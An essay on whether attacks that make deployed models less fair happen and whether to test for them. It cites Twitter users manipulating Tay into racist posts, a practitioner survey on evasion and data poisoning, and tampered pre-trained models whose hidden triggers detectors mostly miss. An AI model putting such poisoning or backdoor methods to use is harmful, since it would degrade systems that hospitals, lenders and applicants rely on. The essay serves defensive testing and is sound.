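There seems to be no documented case of anyone deliberately attacking a deployed model in medicine, lending or hiring to make it less fair. The closest well-known incident was in 2016, when Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages within a day of its release, partly by feeding it racist language. Tay made no decisions about people, so the attack affected what it wrote rather than how it treated different groups.

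Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. About 17% said yes, but only five described what the researchers counted as an attack on a model. Three of these cases involved misleading inputs. Two of the three concerned driverless cars, and the respondents doubted that anyone had acted on purpose. In the third, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. The other two cases involved poisoning. In one, workers who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. None of the five respondents described an attempt to harm a particular group.

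This is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. The survey is four years old, and only about 13% of respondents worked in healthcare and 5% in finance or insurance. Most organisations would also struggle to recognise an attack on fairness because its effects look like ordinary bias. A company that did recognise one would have little reason to publicise it.

### Whether it is worth testing

Attacks on fairness are likely to be rare, mainly because they earn the attacker very little. A criminal who breaks into a hospital's network can steal records or demand a ransom, but gains nothing by making a pneumonia detector miss more women. The attacker usually also needs access to the training data and some way of telling the groups apart. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, practitioners who dismissed poisoning as irrelevant to them most often said that outsiders could not reach their data,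 and several doubted that anyone would be motivated to try. An insider who wants to discriminate can use simpler methods, such as choosing a biased label or moving a threshold.

Accidental bias, by contrast, is common. Obermeyer and colleagues found it in software that scored patients across the country, and Bommasani and colleagues found large gaps in about a tenth of the hiring positions they could test. An organisation that can run only one kind of test should therefore test for accidental bias.

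But an attacker can make a system less fair without intending to. Chang and colleagues found that an attack designed only to reduce accuracy can also widen the gap between groups. Resentful labellers could widen it too if their errors happened to fall mostly on a small group. Job seekers who learn to game a screening tool could have the same effect if the trick spreads mainly within one group. Pre-trained models add another risk, because a single tampered model could reach many hospitals.

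Some of the testing also takes little extra work. A developer that already measures how its model handles altered inputs or corrupted labels can report those results separately for each group, provided it knows each person's group and has enough people in each. A hospital can rerun a fixed set of verified cases after every update and compare each group's error rates with the previous ones. This would catch accidental changes as well as deliberate ones, so it is worth doing even if no one attacks the model. Searching for hidden triggers is much harder to justify for an ordinary hospital or lender, because the detectors that Xue and colleagues tried missed most of the tampered models. For now, it makes more sense for the few companies whose pre-trained models many others build on.
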